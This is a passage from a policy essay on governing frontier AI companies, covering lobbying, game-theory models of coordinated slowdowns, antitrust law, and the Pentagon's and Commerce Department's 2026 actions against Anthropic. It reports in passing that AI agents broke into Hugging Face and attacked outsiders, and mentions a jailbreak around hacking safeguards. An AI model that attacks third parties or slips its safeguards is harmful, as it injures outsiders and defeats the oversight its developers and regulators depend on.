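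Election results also don't measure how much the money deters lawmakers, which is part of its purpose. A lawmaker can drop a bill because she fears an expensive primary, without the industry spending anything against her. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future says it will continue spending in the 2028 campaign, so that fear may outlast the group's losses.

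Direct lobbying has produced clearer results. After months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Huang's access to Trump still appears to have changed national policy, while there is no comparable evidence for the $54 million that Leading the Future spent.

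### Why OpenAI and Anthropic ask for binding rules

In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of the largest AI developers. OpenAI had supported state laws before, but CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was its first support for a federal audit requirement. That same month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

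The companies may sincerely fear what they are building. If so, their managers would have good reason to want a law that holds rivals to the same limits, because it would make a slowdown less costly. Anthropic's support for Public First fits this explanation, since the company is paying to elect people who want to regulate it. However, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's stock market filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

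The timing of OpenAI's support for audits fits a concession to a passing threat. The company announced its support two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and seven weeks before the election. Brockman also withdrew from another $25 million donation to Leading the Future that September. But the attack could have changed people's minds as well as frightened them, and Brockman's donations are his own, not the company's.

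Regulation can also hurt rivals. If an audit cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Larger companies may therefore welcome a rule that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. This argument is less convincing for the FRONTIER Act, because its audits would cover only the largest developers. A company that already tests its models thoroughly could still gain an advantage over a careless rival of the same size.

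The last explanation is that the companies want a mild federal law to displace stricter state laws (preemption). The election made preemption more valuable to them, because Democrats gained full control of six more states and many winning candidates had promised to act on technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 19 other organisations opposed replacing state laws with a mild federal one in a letter to Senate leaders. They wanted mandatory federal safety standards that left states free to go further.

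These motives can coexist in one company, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | The company backs rules that cost it more than its rivals, and keeps doing so after public attention fades | It lobbies privately to weaken rules it praises in public |
| Concession to a passing threat | Its support weakens when investigations end or its allies win elections | Its support began before the pressure and outlasts it |
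| Burden on rivals | It asks for requirements that small or less prepared companies can't meet | It supports exemptions or public help for smaller companies |
| Displacing state laws | It drops its support if the federal bill leaves stricter state laws in place | It supports a federal minimum that states can exceed |

A bill in Congress may soon test the last explanation. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If OpenAI still supports the audits in that version, it is much less likely to be motivated by a wish to escape state laws. That motive becomes more likely if OpenAI withdraws its support and objects only to the treatment of state laws.

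On the evidence so far, OpenAI's change of position looks more like a response to pressure than Anthropic's does. Anthropic's spending on candidates is harder to dismiss, although it could reflect both sincere concern and a wish to hold back competitors. Once in force, a law binds companies whatever their motives were. Motives matter most while Congress is writing the bill, because a company that only wants to calm the public will try to remove the provisions that would burden it later.

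### Acting before the pressure fades

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes regulation as a race. Policymakers need time to learn which rules a new technology requires, mostly by watching people use it. Meanwhile, the industry grows and can turn its size into political power, so policymakers may be too weak to impose the right rules once they know what those are.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose policymakers' knowledge and their ability to pass a law change as follows, and that the two chances are independent:

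| Year | Chance of knowing the right rule | Chance of passing it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 38% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 25% | 21% |

If policymakers have to choose the rule and pass it at the same time, year 2 is best. Callander suggests separating the two steps by creating an independent agency early. Congress could set up the agency in year 1, with a 90% chance of success, and let it write the rule in year 4, when it has an 85% chance of getting the rule right. The chance that both steps succeed is about 77%.

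That figure assumes companies can't influence the agency. Callander warned that they might capture it, meaning it would come to serve the industry it regulates. If there is a 50% chance of that by year 4, the combined chance falls to 38%, no better than passing an ordinary law in year 2. An early institution is therefore worth much more if the industry doesn't control its budget or appointments.

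Callander also proposed structuring the industry so that its political strengths are spread across different companies. The companies with the most money could be separate from those that employ the most people and have the most public sympathy. The largest AI companies are moving in the opposite direction by investing more in one another.

The 2026 election complicates the claim that time favours the industry. Callander's four sources of an interest group's power are the votes it can deliver, public sympathy, money and where its supporters live. AI companies gained money in 2026 but lost public sympathy. In an NBC poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More accidents could increase the pressure on the companies, and lawmakers who waited might then get a stronger law.

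Waiting for an accident to build support for oversight is dangerous, and other changes favour the companies. AI stocks accounted for nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic, so a government that disrupts the industry may hurt millions of savers. Developers may become profitable enough to stop needing investors. The public could lose interest, especially since few voters seem to have ranked AI as their top issue. On balance, there is a good case for quickly creating the parts of an oversight institution that do not depend on technical knowledge, such as its funding and its right to demand information, and setting danger thresholds later.

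### How this differs from a revolt

In the franchise model, the elite holds all the formal power until it gives some away, but AI companies have never held that power. Congress can regulate them without their consent, and courts can enforce the law against them. Voters who want oversight can elect officials who will impose it, without overthrowing anyone.

But those officials have their own interests. Trump helped Huang regain his job, and governors may want the investment that data centres bring. Voters cannot directly remove a company's managers. They can remove a politician who protects AI companies, but they choose between candidates on many issues at once.

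Elections also come more regularly than revolts did. In the model, an elite that faces frequent threats can prevent revolt with temporary payments. AI companies might respond to elections similarly, by publishing more safety reports or delaying an unpopular data centre in an election year. Such concessions would work less well if AI rarely became an important election issue, because voters would have good reason to demand a lasting law while they had politicians' attention.

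The companies also have much less to lose than the rich in the model, who lose everything they own in a successful revolt. An audit law would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with their AI models and most of their income. They may therefore concede little in advance to avoid such a law, but they also have less reason to keep fighting a moderate one.

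## Can rival AI firms bind one another?

A law would hold every AI developer to the same limits, but Congress may take years to pass one. The developers could instead agree with one another to slow down, but each would still have to worry that a rival would break the agreement first.

### The cost of slowing down alone

A company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals and may not make the world safer. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. If the new leader were less careful, the world might be in more danger.

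In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 after their own systems attacked outsiders. A company has less reason to stop when its rivals' models pose the same danger as its own.

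### When an agreement can last

Suppose two companies decide each year whether to hold back or race. The payoffs are invented:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If the companies play only once, each earns more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI labs.

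Repetition gives each company a way to punish the other. Both can agree to hold back, and each can threaten to race in every later year if the other cheats. Let T be the payoff from cheating, R the payoff from cooperating and P the payoff when both cheat. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of 1 received next year. A company that keeps its word gets R every year, while one that cheats gets T once and P in every year after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

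R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A company that cheats gets 2 more this year and 2 less in every later year, so it will keep its word if it cares at least half as much about each year as about the one before.

Now suppose one year of racing could win a decisive lead, so that T is 20. The threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89, because the immediate gain from cheating is 17, while punishment still lowers the cheat's payoff by only 2 a year.

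A company's d also depends on how likely it thinks the game is to continue. If it values next year's money at 95% of this year's, but sees a 20% chance that someone will win outright before then, its d is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. That is enough to sustain the agreement when T is 5 but not when T is 20. A big enough lead can also remove the punishment. If nobody can catch up with a company that cheats, it goes on earning 5 every year and will never prefer the 3 it would earn by keeping the agreement, however patient it is.

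The formula assumes that the other company notices after one year. If noticing takes two years, d² has to reach the threshold, so d must be at least 0.71 when T is 5 and 0.95 when T is 20.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each company expects the other to race, neither gains by holding back. The threat to race forever after a breach is also less convincing because the punisher would also lose 2 a year. Both companies would do better to forgive and start again, and a company that expects forgiveness has less reason not to cheat.

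The model also leaves out that real companies differ in size, can slow down by degrees and face payoffs that change as the technology improves. It includes only the companies' payoffs, not the public's, so the same formula would describe two companies conspiring to keep prices high.

### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether developers could do better by choosing to make binding promises. In its model, two developers race towards a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer spends resources on safety in each round and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one spends nothing on safety and moves faster, but it may lose everything it has gained in a disaster. Developers who finish together share the prize.

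Suppose the prize is 100, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but face a 50% chance of disaster, and the costs and earnings along the way are negligible. Winnings are measured per unit of time, so finishing faster makes a prize worth 1.5 times as much. Two safe developers get 50 each, and two unsafe ones expect 37.5 each. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one expects 75 and leaves the safe one with nothing. Each developer therefore has a reason to be unsafe, even though both would do better if both were safe.

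At other levels of risk, this conflict disappears:

| Chance of disaster | What is better for the developers as a group | What they end up doing without promises or penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

If s is the speed of an unsafe developer, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

Punishing every unsafe developer helps in the middle range of risk. In the lowest range it does harm, because it discourages risks that leave the developers better off on average. The loss is greatest when punishing harms the punisher little and slows the other developer a lot. A regulator could avoid this loss by punishing only when the risk is high enough, but it would have to know the risk and the speed of the race in advance.

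Han and colleagues instead let each pair of developers promise to be safe before they start. The promise takes effect only if both agree. A developer can be punished only for breaking it, and the punishment slows that developer down. Some developers in the model make false promises, some refuse to promise anything, and some keep their word but leave punishment to others. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful.

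In the middle range, these promises made developers safer than punishment alone did, and they did not suppress useful risk-taking in the lowest range. They worked whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty.

The lowest range deserves some suspicion. A 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in the model because only the developer who took the risk suffers losses. If a disaster could also harm millions of other people, racing would be worth it only at a much lower risk. Developers in the model can also slow down a cheat. Real AI companies have few lawful ways to do that to a rival, so an outside institution matters more in practice than in the model.

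### "We will if they will"

Honest developers in this model act safely only when the other side has promised to do so too. Anthropic made a similar offer in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Two promises to delay remain in its safety policy, and one of them also depends on what competitors do.

A conditional promise protects a company from being the only one to hold back. If both companies in the first example make such a promise, and each can check on the other, neither can end up with 0 while its rival gets 5. That leaves them a choice between 3 each and 1 each.

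Such promises are also easy to make, because a company can win praise for one while expecting that its rivals will never meet the condition. The promise is more credible if the company accepts some burden to help meet the condition, such as letting outsiders verify its own work. Anthropic itself said that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a procedure that supplies some of those details. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain work. The others learn of the failure and pause similar work. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

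Such a scheme is easier to run with only a few companies. Five developers form 10 pairs that need to trust each other, while 50 would form 1,225. But rivals can mostly see only the models a company releases. A company might hold back its releases and quietly use a stronger model to speed up its own research, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to admit embedded evaluators matter for any agreement on pace. Technical checks on the use of computing power could also help.

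A company's promise is more likely to fail if it depends on every rival taking part. If it depends on four others, each with an independent 90% chance of complying, all four will comply only about 66% of the time. The companies could instead agree to start once most of them have joined, but this leaves the rest free to race.

Even one outsider can undo an agreement. In the earlier example of a pause that costs 100, 60 of the loss comes from rivals who carry on, so a penalty of 40 is enough if everyone pauses. If an outsider takes half of the business that those rivals would have taken, the cost of pausing rises to 70. The penalty is then too small, and the members have reason to break their promises even though none of them has cheated.

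### The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he wanted the labs to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

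Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this on its own.
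2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He welcomed federal safety standards but said his company did not need to wait for them, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*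 (ETV Bharat, 2026).

President Trump rejected the idea. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies do not appear to have agreed on a joint speed limit by early December 2026. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House Accord mainly concerns how each company supervises itself.

By November, Amodei was putting more emphasis on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but described stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Those requirements are much weaker than a speed limit.

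Amodei also defended acting alone. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators too supports his view that good practices can spread through competition. But admitting evaluators hurts a company far less than falling behind would, so the promise is weak evidence that rivals would copy a slowdown.

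### Competition law

An agreement to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause could count as one, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

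Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
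|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but still a risk |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High |
| A law orders companies to stop at set thresholds | Largely disappears |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make an agreement between the companies more binding, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, so a slowdown that cost customers $1 billion could lead to a $3 billion award. Even a company that expected to win might not want years of litigation.

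Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the leading labs discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of what such an agreement would involve. Earlier in 2026, senators had sought to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

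Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would help Anthropic at the expense of newer companies. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

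Rival companies could use a safety agreement to delay expensive improvements and keep prices high, so suspicion of such agreements is reasonable. An agreement would be easier to trust if an outsider ran the safety tests, the restrictions ended when a model passed, and the companies never discussed prices or customers.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted government guidance. A company can already request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would likely challenge a plan. Guidance is easier to revise than a law, but it would not stop state attorneys general from suing.

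Altman's view that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption is right about safety measures they can take separately, such as admitting evaluators. It is less helpful for a joint limit on pace. A law imposing that limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem and would also cover companies that refused to join.

### Chinese and open-weight rivals

American law would still leave foreign developers free to race. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were a little over four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Many open-weight models come from China.

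If the American leaders stopped and these developers kept up their pace, the gap would close in a little over four months. If the leaders instead went half as fast, it would take more than eight months. Amodei made a similar argument for slowing down instead of stopping, writing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

The followers might also slow down if they had no new American models to learn from. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips. But those controls may make China less willing to cooperate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

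Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. The United States and China have so far set up a channel for reporting incidents.

Open-weight models pose a further problem because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A developer that joined the agreement later could stop releasing new models, but its old ones would stay in use.

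The gap also limits how long a slowdown can delay a dangerous capability. Suppose the American leaders would reach that capability in six months and their rivals in ten. If only the Americans slow down, they can delay its arrival by at most four months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to make AI safer. For a delay that long, the rivals would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because they could not keep up the pace on their own.

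## Can governments promise not to abuse the power to oversee?

A law could make American developers slow down together, but it would also give the government power over each of them. A company that opens its models to inspectors and stops work when ordered to has to trust officials not to misuse that power. They could go easy on a company that supports the president, punish one that criticises him, or take control of a valuable model. The company also has to trust whoever replaces those officials after the next election.

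The government therefore has a commitment problem with its promises as well as its threats. It gains from promising to treat companies fairly, because they will share more about their models if they believe the promise. Once they have shared that information, the government may gain more by breaking its promise, as the Stuart kings broke theirs to their lenders.

### Hold-up

Economists speak of hold-up when one party exploits another that has already made an investment or concession it can't take back.

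Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government offers a licence worth 100 to any company that spends 40 on letting inspectors examine and halt its models. A company accepts, expecting to gain 60. After it has spent the 40, an official threatens to withdraw the licence unless the company does him a favour that costs it 80. The company would lose 40 by refusing and 20 by complying, so it complies, and ends up worse off than if it had never opened its models.

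A company can anticipate such a demand. If it puts the chance at q, it expects to gain 60 − 80q by accepting oversight, so it will refuse if q is above 75%. This also hurts honest officials, who can't prove that their successors will be honest. A law could force the company to take part, but its staff would still have reason to tell inspectors as little as possible.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

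US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

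On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

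Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March, and Anthropic challenged the penalties in two courts.

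| Penalty | Ruling |
|---|---|
| All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Military contractors may not do any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Exclusion from national security systems, under a law that dates from 2010 | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Exclusion from Pentagon procurement, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Lawful (Washington, September) |

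The government argued that elected leaders should make military decisions and that no supplier should be able to veto them. This is a serious point, because a company that decides which lawful operations its product may support has power over public policy that no voter gave it. The Pentagon also said it could not trust Anthropic not to interfere with future versions of Claude.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also showed that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or switch off a deployed model, and the government stopped claiming that it could.

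In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

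Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Companies that work with a government always risk losing its business. But a penalty that affects a company's business with other customers is much more powerful. Anthropic estimated that these penalties would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions and had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. But it held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered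 necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's reasoning could also apply to other AI developers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is true of every developer. But the majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, so a company with no such history might fare better.

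The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work, but the rest of the government may still use it. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

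The dispute also shows how hard it is for rivals to resist a government together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But OpenAI took Pentagon business while the government was punishing Anthropic. A government loses much less by punishing one supplier when another is ready to replace it.

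### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order also led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

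The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for certain hacking tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The law firm described the government's action as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If the jailbreak was as serious as they feared, attackers could have used it to find weaknesses in other people's software while lawyers argued. Anthropic itself said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

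The order came while the company and the Pentagon were fighting in court, so it could have been another punishment, but the jailbreak would explain it equally well. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, because Commerce didn't have to persuade a judge before issuing the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies.

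The government was willing to disrupt the business of Anthropic, a leading developer, despite the economic risk. It acted within days of the release of two models, but it targeted only those two, and customers could still use older ones. Threats to halt a single model are therefore easier to believe than threats to close a whole company.

### Dean Ball's case against a central regulator

Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, opposes putting a central regulator in charge of AI. He also joined a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

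One of his objections is that the largest companies could capture a new agency. They have the most lawyers and the most to gain from shaping the rules, and the agency will need their help to understand the technology. The agency may end up protecting them from smaller competitors.

He also thinks a regulator would know too little. Developers learn what their models can do long before officials hear about it, and the technology changes faster than an agency can write rules. An agency might spend two years writing a rule for a kind of model that companies have stopped building by the time the rule is finished.

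Ball also worries that officials could use the power politically. Whoever wins the next election inherits the regulator and any power it has to stop a model. A president could delay a critic's product, or let it through once its answers became more flattering. Many people now use AI to write and look things up, so control over models would also give officials some control over what people say and read.

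In 2025 Ball proposed that the government instead license private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from some lawsuits.

### The case for building capacity early

The events of 2026 support Ball's fear that officials would use oversight powers politically, but they weaken the case for having no regulator. The administration had no AI agency to misuse, yet it punished Anthropic with procurement law and stopped Fable 5 with export controls. Neither power depended on an AI law. A new law could replace broad powers like these with a narrower one, but unless it explicitly restricted the old powers, it would give officials another power to misuse.

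Ball's point about knowledge is a reason to start early, because officials learn about models by testing them, and that takes staff, secure computers and years of practice. Without that experience, they have to take a company's word or issue a crude order. The June directive was crude because it was meant to keep a hacking tool away from foreigners but also took it away from every American customer. Experienced evaluators might have asked Anthropic to block the affected tasks and leave the rest running.

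Capture is a problem for private certifiers too. They depend on fees from the companies they assess, so a developer can take its business to the most lenient one. The government would have to supervise the certifiers, which would require technical staff. Ball's system does have the advantage that no single official controls every certificate.

Limits on the overseer are probably also easier to agree on early. Neither party knows who will be president in 2029, so each has some reason to protect companies from the other. After a disaster, Congress would be more likely to grant sweeping powers in a hurry. Congress could make safeguards against abuse a condition of granting the power to halt models.

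### Ways to bind the overseer

A law can set **narrow triggers**, which are specific conditions under which officials may act. The 2010 law applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The 2018 law also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which describes much of what any software company does. A trigger based on a named test would leave less room for interpretation, but it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

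If officials needed a judge's approval before penalizing an AI company, court delays would hurt the government instead of the company. Anthropic won a temporary order against most of the penalties Trump had announced four weeks earlier, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to military needs during a conflict than to one company's financial losses, MeriTalk reported, so the Pentagon's ban stayed in force for more than six months before a ruling. Even if their approval were required, judges may defer to officials on security, and few of them know much about AI.

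A time limit could make an order lapse after 14 days unless a court renewed it. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 19 days, so under that rule the Commerce Department would have had to defend it before a judge or let it end early. However, some dangers take longer than 14 days to fix, and courts might come to renew orders automatically.

Commissioners who serve fixed, overlapping terms, and whom a president cannot dismiss at will, have less reason to do him favours. But these protections work only if the courts enforce them. In 2025, Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific failings such as neglect of duty. Fixed terms also make it harder for a new government to replace commissioners who are too close to the industry.

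**Published reasons and appeal.** The 2010 law required the Pentagon to explain in writing why it needed to exclude Anthropic and why no milder measure would do. The Pentagon wrote a four-page memo, but only after two of the three actions that Judge Lin reviewed, and the government changed its explanation during the case. Having the reasons in writing helped Lin see that they were weak. Publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers, though, so a judge might sometimes have to read them in private.

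Courts also have to enforce these procedures. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors in the California case, and Lin held that they mattered. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit's majority excused similar errors because following the procedure would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Under that reasoning, a procedure cannot restrain an official who has already made up his mind. Officials also rarely face personal penalties when a court cancels their orders, so they may think an unlawful threat is worth trying.

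Congress can repeal any of these safeguards. Constitutional rights are the best protection against future governments because they are much harder to remove. Even so, the two courts disagreed about whether the government had violated Anthropic's rights.

### Anthropic's court clause and the cost of delay

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that includes a safeguard against abuse of oversight. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only through a federal court. Anthropic benefits from limits on the government's power over it, but any other developer would too.

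An example with invented numbers shows the harm such a safeguard could cause. Suppose a dangerous model does 10 units of damage a day for 20 days unless someone halts it, and an abusive halt does 5 units a day for 20 days. A judge takes seven days to decide, and approves 90% of justified halts and 20% of abusive ones.

| Procedure | Average damage prevented by a justified halt | Average damage done by an abusive halt |
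|---|---|---|
| The agency acts alone | 200 | 100 |
| The agency acts at once, but the halt ends after seven days unless the judge approves it | 187 | 48 |
| The judge must approve first | 117 | 20 |

Letting the agency act alone is best if fewer than 20% of halts are abusive. Requiring approval first is best if more than about 71% are abusive. In between, the temporary halt is best.

These numbers leave out some of the harm from abuse. An official can extract favours by threatening a halt that he never orders, and he is less able to do that if he first needs a judge's approval. But if the model did all its damage on the first day, a halt that had to wait for a judge would come too late to prevent any of it.

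Anthropic's clause resembles the last row, but it need not be so slow. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. If Commerce could ask for one, the clause would work more like the temporary halt. The clause would also have to cover export controls, or Commerce could avoid the court by issuing another order like the one in June.

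The clause does less to prevent favouritism. A judge can refuse a halt that Commerce requests but can't make Commerce request one. The commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so a company with a friend in the White House might never face a request. Congress could let an independent commission ask the court for halts too, but then a second group of officials could threaten the companies with one.

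## Can a company's charter, trust or board bind it?

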